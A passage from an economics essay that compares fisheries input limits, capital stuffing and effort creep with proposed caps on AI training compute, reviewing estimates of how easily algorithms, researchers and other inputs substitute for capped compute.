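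The limit had more effect than the catch figure suggests. The stock at the end of the five years was about 50% larger than with the longer season. Operators caught far fewer prawns in the first year, which left more to breed and raised catches in later years. To keep the stock at the level that a single owner of the whole fishery would have chosen, managers needed a season of about 12 weeks if operators could upgrade their boats freely, or 22 weeks if upgrades were banned. Under the ban, some operators responded by fishing more weeks of the permitted season, but the fleet as a whole still earned about A$6 million more over the five years than with a 22-week season and free upgrades.

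A second cap on AI developers could cover the compute they use for experiments or for running finished models. It would be most valuable if those uses substitute well for large training runs. The simulation assumes that managers can enforce the ban on upgrades perfectly, which British Columbia's experience with tonnage rules gives reason to doubt.

### How much of the surplus owners keep

Many fisheries limit the number of boats and end the season once the fleet has taken its permitted catch. Extra gear then doesn't increase the fleet's total catch. *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery* (Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart, 2011) found that the rent, or surplus, owners earn under such rules depends on the elasticity of substitution.

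A small example based on the formula above shows why. Each boat in a large fleet lands fish worth $200,000 a year, and its owner spends $100,000 of that on gear. The price of fish then doubles. Each owner buys more gear to get a larger share of the catch, but the others do the same, so the shares stay equal and the season ends sooner. Every boat now earns $400,000, but owners keep very different amounts of it:

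| Elasticity | Spending on gear per boat | Left for the owner, before the cost of the boat | Season, if it was 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $244,000 | $156,000 | 61 days |
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 71 days |
| 0.5 | $156,000 | $244,000 | 82 days |
| 0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 100 days |

If gear replaces boats easily, owners spend most of the extra revenue on racing each other; otherwise they keep it, because they can't usefully spend it. Real fisheries are more complicated than this example. When Deacon and colleagues ran simulations with data from the Alaskan pollock fishery, a steady change in the price of fish or of the uncapped inputs sometimes moved the surplus and the length of the season first one way and then the other. A manager there could not safely assume that higher fish prices would always make owners better off or always shorten the season.

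A compute cap by itself has no equivalent of the fishery's closing date. If the value of capable models doubled, developers would spend more on researchers and data, as boat owners do on gear. But the extra spending would make their models more capable, whereas in the fishery it only shortens the season. The size of that gain in capability would depend on the same elasticity that determines how much money boat owners waste.

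### Why inefficient limits last

If input limits waste so much money, it is puzzling that governments keep them. Some economists have argued that fishers want them, either because highly skilled captains fear that a new system would take away their advantage or because weaker captains want rules that hold back the stronger ones. *Instrument choice in a fishery* (Boyce, 2004) finds both explanations incomplete, because either group could have made more money by asking for tradable catch quotas and receiving them free.

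Boyce models a regulator who weighs the interests of captains, consumers and the businesses that sell inputs to fishers. The season closes when the fleet reaches a fixed catch. A short, frantic season requires a lot of equipment, which benefits the suppliers. If the regulator restricts the equipment on each boat but lets anyone enter, more boats join until the surplus is gone, and under some conditions the fleet as a whole buys more equipment than before. The regulator in this model chooses such a rule only if suppliers' interests count far more than captains'.

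In this model, when the number of boats is limited, owners still put more equipment on each boat, but the season lengthens and the fleet as a whole buys less, so captains gain and suppliers lose. Boyce thinks this explains why most fisheries that limit boats also restrict equipment, while very few that restrict only equipment go on to limit boats, since suppliers who benefit from the equipment restrictions would lose from a limit on boats.

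Some of Boyce's examples are hard to explain as conservation. After the Second World War, salmon fishers in Bristol Bay, Alaska, were not allowed to use motor-powered boats or winches, so they had to sail and pull in their nets by hand. Alaska also limited salmon boats that used drift nets to 32 feet. Some captains complied by cutting off the front of the bow and closing the hole with a fibreglass wall, which made the boat less seaworthy and did not protect fish.

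The theory is plausible but hard to test, because Boyce infers the weight regulators give each group from the rules they chose and has no separate measure of the groups' influence. The model also treats tradable quotas as the ideal, and so leaves out discarding, misreporting and the cost of counting fish, any of which might lead an honest regulator to prefer input limits. *Overharvesting the traditional fishery with a captured regulator* examines a more direct form of influence, in which the industry presses for looser effort limits and the regulator permits overfishing.

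Among suppliers to AI developers, chip makers would have the most to lose from a compute cap. They would probably oppose a cap on total compute, but might object much less to a cap on each company, since it could leave room for more companies to buy chips. Researchers and data sellers might gain from either kind of cap, because developers would bid more for their labor and data. If Boyce is right about fisheries, the kind of cap that gets adopted after lobbying could differ from the kind that best reduces risk.

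### What a better method is worth to its owner

Suppose a skipper may fish 100 days a year and catches one tonne a day. Fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, and a day at sea costs $500. For $10,000 a year, the skipper can rent a sonar that raises the daily catch by 10%. With the limit on days, the sonar adds ten tonnes a year, worth $20,000, so the skipper rents it.

Suppose the government replaces the limit on days with a quota of 100 tonnes. The sonar lets the skipper catch the same 100 tonnes in about 91 days, which saves roughly $4,500. That is less than the rent, so the skipper goes without it. If the rent were $3,000 a year, the skipper would take the sonar under either rule, but under the quota it would reduce days at sea and leave the catch unchanged.

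A limit on effort therefore makes it profitable to catch more per unit of effort. Under a limit on catch, the owner does better by cutting the cost of each tonne or selling it for a higher price. Cutting costs also pays under an effort limit, but the owner can also make money by catching more fish, which is more harmful. If every skipper with a limit on days rents the sonar, the fleet takes more fish, the stock shrinks, and much of the gain disappears.

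A quota removes that problem only if managers set it well and can enforce it. Squires, Maunder and colleagues (2017), in *Effort rights-based management*, conclude that the choice between rights to a set amount of fishing effort and rights to a set amount of catch depends on the fishery, and that managers increasingly combine the two. They add that either kind by itself protects only the target species, not other animals caught in the net. Similarly, a limit on an AI model's skill in biology would not limit its skill at hacking.

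Another reason the contrast is weaker in AI is that a capability limit would still leave a strong incentive to improve algorithms. Suppose a developer discovers how to train an equally capable model with half the compute. It could use the discovery to build a more capable model under a compute cap, or to halve its training costs under a capability limit, saving $500 million on a billion-dollar run. Such improvements would be ready for use if the capability limit ended or a developer decided to break it.

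### Compute works at two stages

Applying the two-input model to AI requires deciding what the inputs are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In one, developers combine training compute with algorithmic efficiency to produce a capable model. In the other, they produce algorithmic efficiency through research, which takes people, existing AI models and compute for experiments.

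By the usual definition of efficiency, halving compute and doubling efficiency at the model-building stage leaves capability unchanged. That definition assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, under which a compute cap sets no ceiling on capability. It is uncertain how quickly developers can raise efficiency when a cap also restricts their research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the constant-elasticity formula to the research stage, with compute for experiments as one input and intellectual work as the other. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, the amount of effective research has a ceiling, however many researchers a company adds. Their estimates of the elasticity range from about 2.6 to roughly zero, depending on how they set up the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)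 assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks.

Efficiency can keep rising even when research is capped, however, because researchers who can do only a fixed amount of work each year still make discoveries, and those discoveries accumulate. Suppose a regulator halves training compute while efficiency is doubling annually. Developers make up the loss in one year. If the cap also covers experiments and slows efficiency growth to 25% a year, they need about three years. A compute cap that slows research can delay the recovery, but if the cap stays at a fixed number of operations, capability will eventually return to its old level unless progress in algorithms stops.

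In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a cap that applies only to single training runs could speed up research on algorithms, at least for a while. This version assumes that researchers learn from experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. If a regulator halves the maximum size of a run, each of these experiments also becomes half as large, so the same research budget covers twice as many.

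Past discoveries suggest that a cap on compute would have to be very tight to slow research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them needed almost none. About half would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The original experiments behind the transformer, the design most language models use, ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

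The estimates cover only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works at scale. On the other hand, researchers who were short of compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a given cap would block more of today's research than it would have in the past.

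Some discoveries are also of little use without a lot of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the transformer greatly improves performance in large training runs but helps relatively little in small ones. This makes a tight cap more effective than the usual definition of efficiency implies, because the uncapped input becomes less useful as the cap tightens. The paper also lists ways researchers might need less compute, such as predicting large-scale results from small experiments or working on methods that need no experiments.

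Developers can also replace training compute with compute used at run time. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this is already the main way leading developers improve their models. If so, a cap on training alone would leave one of the closest substitutes for training compute uncapped, since much the same chips can be used for both.

### Algorithms can be copied

A stronger engine adds to the catch of only one boat, so each owner has to buy one. A developer that finds a better training method can use it on all of its computers at almost no extra cost, and its competitors can use it too once they learn how it works. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek.

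A compute cap weakens faster than a limit on boats because developers can copy each other's methods, so one discovery can raise what every developer gets from its allowance. But copying also reduces the reward for making the discovery. A skipper keeps the extra fish a new engine brings in, whereas a developer may spend less on research if its competitors will soon copy the results. A cap might therefore prompt less new research than the fishing record suggests. Developers can protect their reward by keeping methods secret, which also slows the spread of those methods.

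On balance, copying probably weakens a cap. Developers already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms, so they would make many discoveries even if the cap prompted few, and each discovery would then spread to companies that had paid nothing for it.

### One dangerous model may be enough

Managers of a fishery care about the total catch. If one boat in ten doubles its catch and the others don't change theirs, the total rises by 10%, which a healthy stock can probably sustain. But if one AI developer in ten builds a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it hardly matters that the other nine built much less capable models.

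The elasticity in the two-input model describes a typical producer, but a regulator trying to prevent even one dangerous AI model has to consider the most successful developer. Suppose each of ten developers under a cap has an independent 5% chance in a given year of finding a method that lets it build a dangerous model. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. A cap that holds back the average developer could therefore easily fail to prevent a dangerous model.

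A cap that developers can partly offset with other inputs can also be enough if models become dangerous only above a certain level of capability. In a fishery, every extra tonne caught reduces the stock a little, so it matters if a fleet regains 80% of its old catch. Suppose models in the earlier example become dangerous at an output of 1.2, and the elasticity is 0.5. Developers with half their compute then can't raise output above 1, however much they spend on other inputs. The cap prevents the harm completely, even if they recover nearly all the capability they lost.

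Some AI risks have no such line. Fraud and spam, for example, probably grow with the number of people who use capable models, so the comparison with a total catch works better for those harms.

### Fish can recover, but a release may be permanent

Fish that survive can breed, so managers often get a chance to correct a limit that was too loose. Western Australia's lobsters recovered after managers cut the number of pots. Some stocks take much longer to recover. The cod off Newfoundland were still depleted decades after Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

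A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off. Once other people have copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can reliably recall them. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Developers routinely save many copies during training, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that no copy remained.

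Barnett judges the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and progress in algorithms, "almost impossible" to reverse, but rates losing track of existing chips as difficult. These are judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to see how a government could make researchers everywhere forget a published method.

If harm could be permanent, it is risky to rely on a cap that weakens over time. A fisheries manager can tighten a limit after seeing the stock decline, but an AI regulator who waits for comparable evidence may act too late. The regulator would have to set the cap well below the level that seems dangerous and lower it before problems appeared.

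But permanence also gives compute caps an advantage over capability limits that effort limits don't have over catch limits. A boat that exceeds its quota by one tonne does little harm, but by the time an inspector finds that a finished model is too capable, someone may already have copied it. A compute cap applies before the model exists. A regulator enforcing a capability limit could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run early, but only if the tests revealed the danger in time.

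### There are few makers of leading chips

Fisheries managers often had to deal with hundreds or thousands of boats, built in many places and owned by people who could modify them in any harbour. By contrast, a handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and manufacturing equipment. Barnett argues that this concentration makes it fairly easy for governments to monitor new chips, but that tracking chips already sold is considerably harder. Smuggling and secret stockpiles would make tracking them harder still.

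This concentration makes a compute cap easier to enforce, because a regulator can track the chips. It doesn't by itself make compute harder to replace with other inputs. British Columbia's officials could count licensed salmon boats well enough, but owners got around the limit by increasing what each boat could catch. Even if a regulator had a perfect register of chips, AI developers could get around a compute cap in a similar way by improving their algorithms.

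The register would help more if it let the regulator limit several uses of compute at once. Developers then couldn't avoid a limit on training by shifting the same chips to experiments or to running models for longer. They might instead try to train one model across many small sites that the regulator doesn't watch. Barnett expects better methods for distributed training to weaken a cap, and suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips, though this would require more intrusive inspections.

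Barnett also points out that relatively few people can improve the most advanced models, so governments might be able to restrict some of the research that would undermine a cap. Few fisheries managers could have stopped engineers from designing better engines. Restricting researchers would matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves, but those systems also run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run equals its compute for running models, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and divided by the compute each one needs. A cap on all of a company's compute would therefore limit its automated researchers too. But if the cap allowed 10,000 of them and they doubled algorithmic efficiency, the same chips could run 20,000.

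## Statistical estimates of how easily inputs replace each other

Economists have estimated how easily inputs replace each other in several fishing fleets, and Whitfill and Wu made the first such estimate for leading AI companies. The fishing results differ by fleet, type of boat and which input managers restrict. For the AI companies, the estimated elasticity of substitution is either 2.58 or about zero from the same data, depending on the statistical model.

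### New England trawlers

*Public regulation and the structure of production in multiproduct industries* (Squires, 1987) studied 42 trawlers that fished for cod, haddock and flounder off New England in 1980 and 1981, when officials were barely enforcing catch limits. Squires used landings records, tax returns and local wages to estimate how a boat's profit depended on the prices of fish, labour, fuel and capital (the boat, its engine and its gear). The fitted equation shows how an owner's use of each input changes when the price of another rises.

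A limit on capital has two opposing effects on the use of crew and fuel. An owner with a smaller boat may fish less and so need less of both, but may need more of both to land a given catch. Squires found that the first effect was larger in New England, so a limit on any one input would reduce the use of all three. For a given catch, however, some inputs could still replace others, so Squires warned that limiting only the number of boats could lead to capital stuffing.

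Squires still preferred limiting inputs over the separate catch limits that managers had set for cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder. A trawl net catches several species together, so a crew that had reached its limit for one species could keep fishing for the others and either throw the excess back or land it illegally.

The trawlers in the sample averaged 120 tons, compared with 70 for the whole fleet, and many were new. At 81% of the data points, the fitted equation also breaks a condition that economic theory sets for profit-maximising firms. Squires suggests that grouping some 50 minor species together may have contributed.

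A second paper on the same boats shows that such results can depend on the model. Managers who count "fishing effort" as a single number assume that owners choose their mix of inputs without regard to which fish they are after. The first paper rejects that assumption, but Squires (1987), in *Fishing Effort*, tested it with the same 42 trawlers in the same two years and could not reject it. The first model controlled for the region of a boat's home port, and the second for the number of days the rest of the fleet spent at sea.

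### Salmon boats that already faced a limit

According to Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, ordinary elasticities can mislead when the government already restricts an input, because they describe how an owner who can choose every input freely responds to prices. A salmon fisher in British Columbia could not respond to the price of tonnage by building a larger boat. A regulator there needed to know how much more gear an owner would use if the tonnage limit fell by 1%. Dupont measured this with the elasticity of intensity.

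Suppose an owner who loses 1% of tonnage uses 0.5% more gear, and owners free to choose would cut their tonnage by 3% if its price rose by 1%. The ordinary elasticity between the price of tonnage and the use of gear is then 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. A regulator who mistook this for the response to a limit would expect three times as much substitution as would occur. If free owners cut their tonnage by only 0.5%, the ordinary elasticity would be 0.25, half the true response to a limit. Dupont thinks Squires found such large elasticities for capital in New England (0.726 with labour and 2.125 with fuel) because owners there responded strongly to the price of capital. The ordinary measure was appropriate for that fleet because the fleet was largely unregulated.

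Dupont used the 1982 survey of 245 salmon boats described earlier to make separate estimates for four types of boat. The table shows the predicted effect of a 10% cut in tonnage on two of these types.

| Input | Seiners (21 boats) | Boats with both gillnets and hooks (60 boats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gear | Rises about 4% | Falls 16%, but too imprecise to rule out no change |
| Fuel | Falls about 3% | Falls about 6% |
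| Labour | Almost no change | Falls about 5% |

Trollers responded much like seiners, and gillnet-only boats responded much like the combination boats. Dupont concluded that the tonnage rules had worked on the two kinds of gillnet boat but not on seiners and trollers, which together landed 62% of the fish. She published the study as *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (1991).

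The conclusion about seiners is stronger than the numbers justify. It rests on 21 boats, and the estimate for gear is only weakly significant. That estimate also measures how much gear owners would add, not how much of the lost catch the gear would recover. An owner who loses 10% of a boat's tonnage and adds 4% more gear has probably not made up the loss. A modest response would fit Dupont's earlier finding that capital stuffing wasted less money in this fishery than having the wrong mix of boats did.

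### Tasmanian lobster and Greek boats

Entry to the Tasmanian rock lobster fishery had been limited since 1967 (Carrington and Chandra, 1986, *A Bioeconomic Model of the Tasmanian Rock Lobster Fishery*). Campbell applied a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to this fishery (1991, *Estimating the elasticity of substitution between restricted and unrestricted inputs*). He found that the unrestricted inputs were poor enough substitutes for the restricted ones to make limiting licences economically worthwhile. Poor substitution is one of the conditions under which Campbell and Lindner had expected buy-outs to work well.

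In neighbouring South Australia, by contrast, lobster fishers offset most of a licence buy-out within a few years. They may have done so by using idle time to fish the same pots more often, rather than by substituting one input for another. An elasticity of substitution does not measure such unused capacity, so a regulator has to check for it separately.

*An Empirical Investigation of the Input Substitutability in the Inshore and Open Sea Fisheries*, by Daouli, Demoussis and Fousekis, draws on interviews with the owners of 74 inshore and 35 open-sea boats in Greece about their fishing in 1995 and 1996. It divides inputs into labour (measured in days of fishing), capital (engine power and tonnage), gear, and consumables such as fuel. On inshore boats, most pairs of inputs had elasticities of substitution above 1. Capital and gear were the exception, so an owner could not easily make up for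 a small boat with better nets and sonar. On open-sea boats, capital, gear and consumables replaced one another poorly, with elasticities below 1.

Labour was easy to replace in both fleets. A limit on fishing days limits labour, so owners could offset it with more powerful boats and more gear. The open-sea fleet's history is consistent with this. Greece began to restrict trawlers' fishing time in the early 1960s. Between 1964 and 1995, the number of boats grew by 1.1% a year and total engine power grew by 4.5% a year, so the average boat's power nearly tripled. Engines improved in many fisheries over those decades, so the restriction on time probably explains only part of the increase.

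The study suggests that limiting both time and engine power could restrain the open-sea boats, because owners would have few good substitutes left. Enforcement would still be difficult. The open-sea boats in the sample averaged 377 horsepower, compared with 312 for the whole fleet in official statistics. Daouli and colleagues attribute the gap to owners underreporting their engine power.

### AI companies: one data set and two answers

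Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest combination of staff and research compute for the research it wants to do. They can then estimate the elasticity of substitution from how that combination changes as prices change. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 1 will use twice as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2 it will use four times as much, and with an elasticity of 0 it will use the same amount.

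Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from this, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. If that is right, companies can easily substitute researchers for compute, and a cap on research compute would do little to slow research.

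The other version of their model measures compute in experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, not in operations, and gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is close to zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

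The same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a company's largest training run grows tenfold. The company buys ten times as much research compute and keeps the same number of staff. Measured in operations, compute became cheaper and the company bought much more of it, so compute and staff look like good substitutes. Measured in experiments, compute became five times as expensive, because each experiment needs ten times the operations at half the price. Yet the company ran as many experiments per employee as before, so the two inputs look impossible to substitute.

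The near-zero estimate is less encouraging for a compute cap than it may seem, because in that version of the model a limit on the largest training runs also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A cap that halved both research compute and the largest runs would leave the number of experiments unchanged. To slow research on algorithms, a regulator would have to cut research compute by a larger percentage than the largest runs.

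### The data behind the AI estimates

AI companies publish few of the figures that such an estimate needs, so Whitfill and Wu had to approximate most of them.

| Needed | Used instead | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | One news report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, applied to every company and year |
| Training compute | Estimates for known models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure when a company released no major model |
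| Number of researchers | Estimates of total staff | Includes operations and product staff |
| Wages | Company accounts for some years, otherwise job adverts and salary websites | Assumes that salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices | Companies own many of their chips, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork |

The assumption about research compute is the most serious problem. Assuming the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, because the method relies only on changes. But nobody knows whether it stayed constant, and the fraction itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. This implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume a third as much, though the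 two figures may separate research from training differently.

The fixed fraction is the biggest problem for the version that counts experiments. It implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, so the data cannot show how research changes when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

They also mention a point in its favour. If the version that counts operations were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the result, yet the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weaker than it looks, because research compute in these data is set at a third of training compute, so the added variable is already part of the equation's outcome variable. Adding it could easily shift the estimate even if the version that counts operations were correct.

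Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data:

| Data | Counting operations | Counting experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates based on operations range from 0.89 to 2.64, and the one for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. But even at 0.89, the ceiling in the equal-weight formula used earlier is roughly 300 times the capped input, which is hardly a constraint. All the estimates in the operations column therefore suggest that compute is fairly easy to replace in research, while all those in the other column suggest that experiments are not. More observations of the same kind would not settle which column to believe.

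### Theory and evidence from 2026

Whitfill and Wu later worked with Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest how AI companies could produce better ones. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. It could more cheaply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a great deal from both together, each input would be a poor replacement for the other.

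Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without growth in compute or human staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that this would require each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and a rough estimate puts the current gain at 9%. The gain has been growing, but if researchers cannot easily replace experiments, it will shrink once they lack the compute to run them.

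*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* addresses the same question with an assumed elasticity of substitution between research tasks. It uses a value of 0.61 from an earlier economic model and also tries values from 0 to 0.83. AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the elasticity hardly affects that result, while the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation. But the paper leaves out compute for experiments, so the simulations cannot show whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration.

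Newer evidence comes from a recent assessment of AI research at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI systems have added enough research labour to roughly double the speed of progress, even though the growth of compute has not accelerated. If a lack of compute for experiments strictly limited research, the extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson therefore rejects the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but thinks a bottleneck could still appear later.

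If Davidson's figure of a doubling is about right, it counts against the near-zero estimate of the elasticity. In the equal-weight formula, extra labour alone can never double output if the elasticity is 0.5 or less. At 0.6, doubling output takes about seven and a half times as much labour. The comparison is inexact because the speed of AI progress is not exactly the output in that formula, and compute and labour may not deserve equal weights. The figure is weaker evidence about what would happen under a tight cap, because the companies' compute was still growing while research sped up.

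### Estimates made under different rules

Fisheries economists discovered another problem when governments changed the rules, and better data would not remove it. Catch records show what skippers chose to do under the incentives of the time. Reimer, Abbott and Wilen (2017), in *Fisheries Production*, argue that many estimates based on such records may mislead managers about a new policy's effects, even in the very short run. Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976.

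Reimer's *Multiple Margins of Fishing Behavior* uses a fleet of about two dozen Bering Sea trawlers to illustrate the problem. They fish for rock sole and other bottom-dwelling fish, and catch halibut by accident. Before 2008 the whole fleet shared a limit on halibut, and managers usually closed a fishery when the boats reached it. A skipper who avoided halibut lost fishing time, while everyone benefited from the longer season. So skippers kept catching halibut and seemed unable to avoid it.

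In 2008 the government began assigning shares of the target fish and the halibut to cooperatives. Skippers in the cooperatives moved away from areas with a lot of halibut, became more likely to leave a spot after a bad haul, and fished less at night, when halibut are more abundant. They caught considerably more rock sole for a given amount of halibut. Reimer, Abbott and Haynie (2017), in *Empirical Models of Fisheries Production*, applied a standard model to records from before the reform and found that it gave a misleading picture of what the fleet could do afterwards, even though the available technology had effectively stayed the same.

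Reimer showed how this can happen by simulating identical boats on a grid where some locations held more halibut than others. When halibut cost skippers nothing and time was scarce, they chose different locations than when halibut was expensive and time was plentiful. An economist who saw only one of these sets of catches would learn only part of what the boats could do. Abbott, Wilen and Reimer, in *Technology or Incentives?*, suspect that standard models reveal more about skippers' incentives to switch between species than about their ability to do so.

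The Bering Sea evidence concerns the choice between species, but the same reasoning applies to inputs. The trawlers Squires studied operated almost without enforced limits, while the salmon boats Dupont studied had been under tonnage rules for about a decade, so some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from the rules rather than the boats.

The AI estimates have the same weakness. The companies that Whitfill and Wu studied mostly bought as much compute as they could afford, at prices that kept falling. They had little reason to find out how far careful planning, theory or small experiments could replace large ones. Like the Bering Sea skippers before 2008, they may have been able to substitute much more than their records show.

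The records also show that companies used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper, whereas a cap would require them to use less. The formula assumes that a company could reverse this change just as easily, but the data include no leading company that halved its compute and hired researchers to make up for it.

The estimates could instead overstate substitution if, as Davidson thinks possible, much progress in algorithms depends on growing scale. But they seem more likely to understate it, because a cap would give developers a strong new reason to look for replacements and, if it lasted for years, time to find them.

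The randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose would only partly solve this problem. A team that received less compute for a few months could borrow methods from colleagues who had more, and would have little reason to develop its own. Cunningham and colleagues' survey, which asks managers what they would achieve with twice the compute, would be easier to adapt. A regulator considering a cap would learn more by asking what managers would do with half as much for several years.

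## How fast fishing and AI get more from the same input

A commercial fishing boat typically becomes 2 to 3% more effective each year. In AI, the compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If both rates continued under a limit, a fleet that lost half its days at sea would take about 27 years to regain its old fishing power, while AI developers who lost half their compute would make up the loss in two to eight months. But the AI rates come from years when nobody capped compute, and developers may need compute to find better methods.

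### Measuring effort creep

A fishing logbook records how much a boat caught and how many days it fished. In the catch equation, catch per day equals q × B, where q is the fraction of the stock that one day of fishing removes and B is the size of the stock. A 5% rise in catch per day could come from a better boat or more plentiful fish, and the logbook doesn't show which.

Researchers can remove the effect of the stock by comparing boats that fish the same grounds in the same season. If boats with a new sonar land 10% more than those without it, the sonar appears to raise q by 10%. But the best skippers often buy new equipment first, so part of that 10% may be due to skill. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, related catch rates in several European fleets to details that managers don't usually count as effort,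 such as the length of net used each day, crew size and the number of winches. Some of these seemed to affect catch rates substantially, so a manager who counts only days at sea may miss much of what determines the catch.

To follow creep over decades, researchers need a separate estimate of the stock, ideally from a research vessel that tows the same net every year. If the survey shows the stock falling by 30% over a decade while commercial boats' catch per day falls by only 10%, q has risen by about 29%, or 2.5% a year.

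In 2019 Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly combined 51 case studies, with data from 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. Fishing power grew by an average of 2% a year, enough to double in 35 years, according to SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*. Another estimate, which covers electronics, nets, engines, deck equipment and ways of handling the catch, is an average of 3.2% a year, enough to double fishing power in 22 years.

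In a University of British Columbia statement, Pauly complains that scientists who advise on policy tend to run short studies and count only nominal effort. Over a three-year study, creep of 2% a year adds up to about 6%, which is easy to mistake for a good season.

Satellite navigation is one of the technologies behind these averages. A skipper with GPS can return to within a few metres of a productive spot at night or in fog, and can tow a net close to a wreck without tearing it. But each device improves a boat's catch only once. If GPS raised the catch by 12% and spread through a fleet in six years, it would add about 1.9% a year over those six years and nothing afterwards. The steady 2% is an average over many such gains, and a researcher who measures creep just after a new device arrives will find a much higher rate.

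These averages describe ordinary technical progress better than they describe owners' reactions to a new limit. Owners can react much faster, as they did in British Columbia's salmon fleet.

Effort creep can also hide the damage it does. Surveys are expensive, so managers often judge a stock by the catch per day. If the stock shrinks by 2.5% a year while boats become 2.6% more effective, the catch per day stays flat, even though half the fish are gone after 27 years. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* (Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of error in records covering about a century. Managers of such a fishery could easily believe that their effort limit was working and see no reason to tighten it.

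An AI regulator who watched only compute could make a similar mistake, because training runs might stay the same size while the models became more capable. The mistake would be easier to catch, since developers advertise their test scores. But the regulator would need internal data, which companies guard closely, to tell how much of a gain came from better methods and how much from extra compute.

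### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to train models with an old and a new method, then compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same result, such as a given pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Researchers usually train several small models with each method, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate how larger runs would perform.

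The other common approach uses models that companies have already released. Researchers collect the models' release dates, training compute and test scores, then estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score. This approach covers the most advanced models, which outsiders can't afford to retrain, but many developers don't publish how much compute they used.

Even a careful comparison gives different answers on different tests. In September 2026 the AI company Magic compared its own training method with those behind leading models whose weights are public. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the measure is loss per byte of text, which avoids distortions from the different ways models split text into tokens. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $500,000. The exact advantage depended on the text and on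 the rival model:

| Test text | Advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 48 times | 47 times |
| Research papers | 45 times | 35 times |
| Maths problems | 127 times | 15 times |

Magic's two rivals look equally inefficient on code. On maths problems, Magic's lead over the other rival is more than eight times its lead over Nvidia's model, perhaps because Nvidia trained its model on more mathematics. A regulator who wanted to adjust a compute cap for efficiency would have to decide which kind of text to measure efficiency on.

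### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

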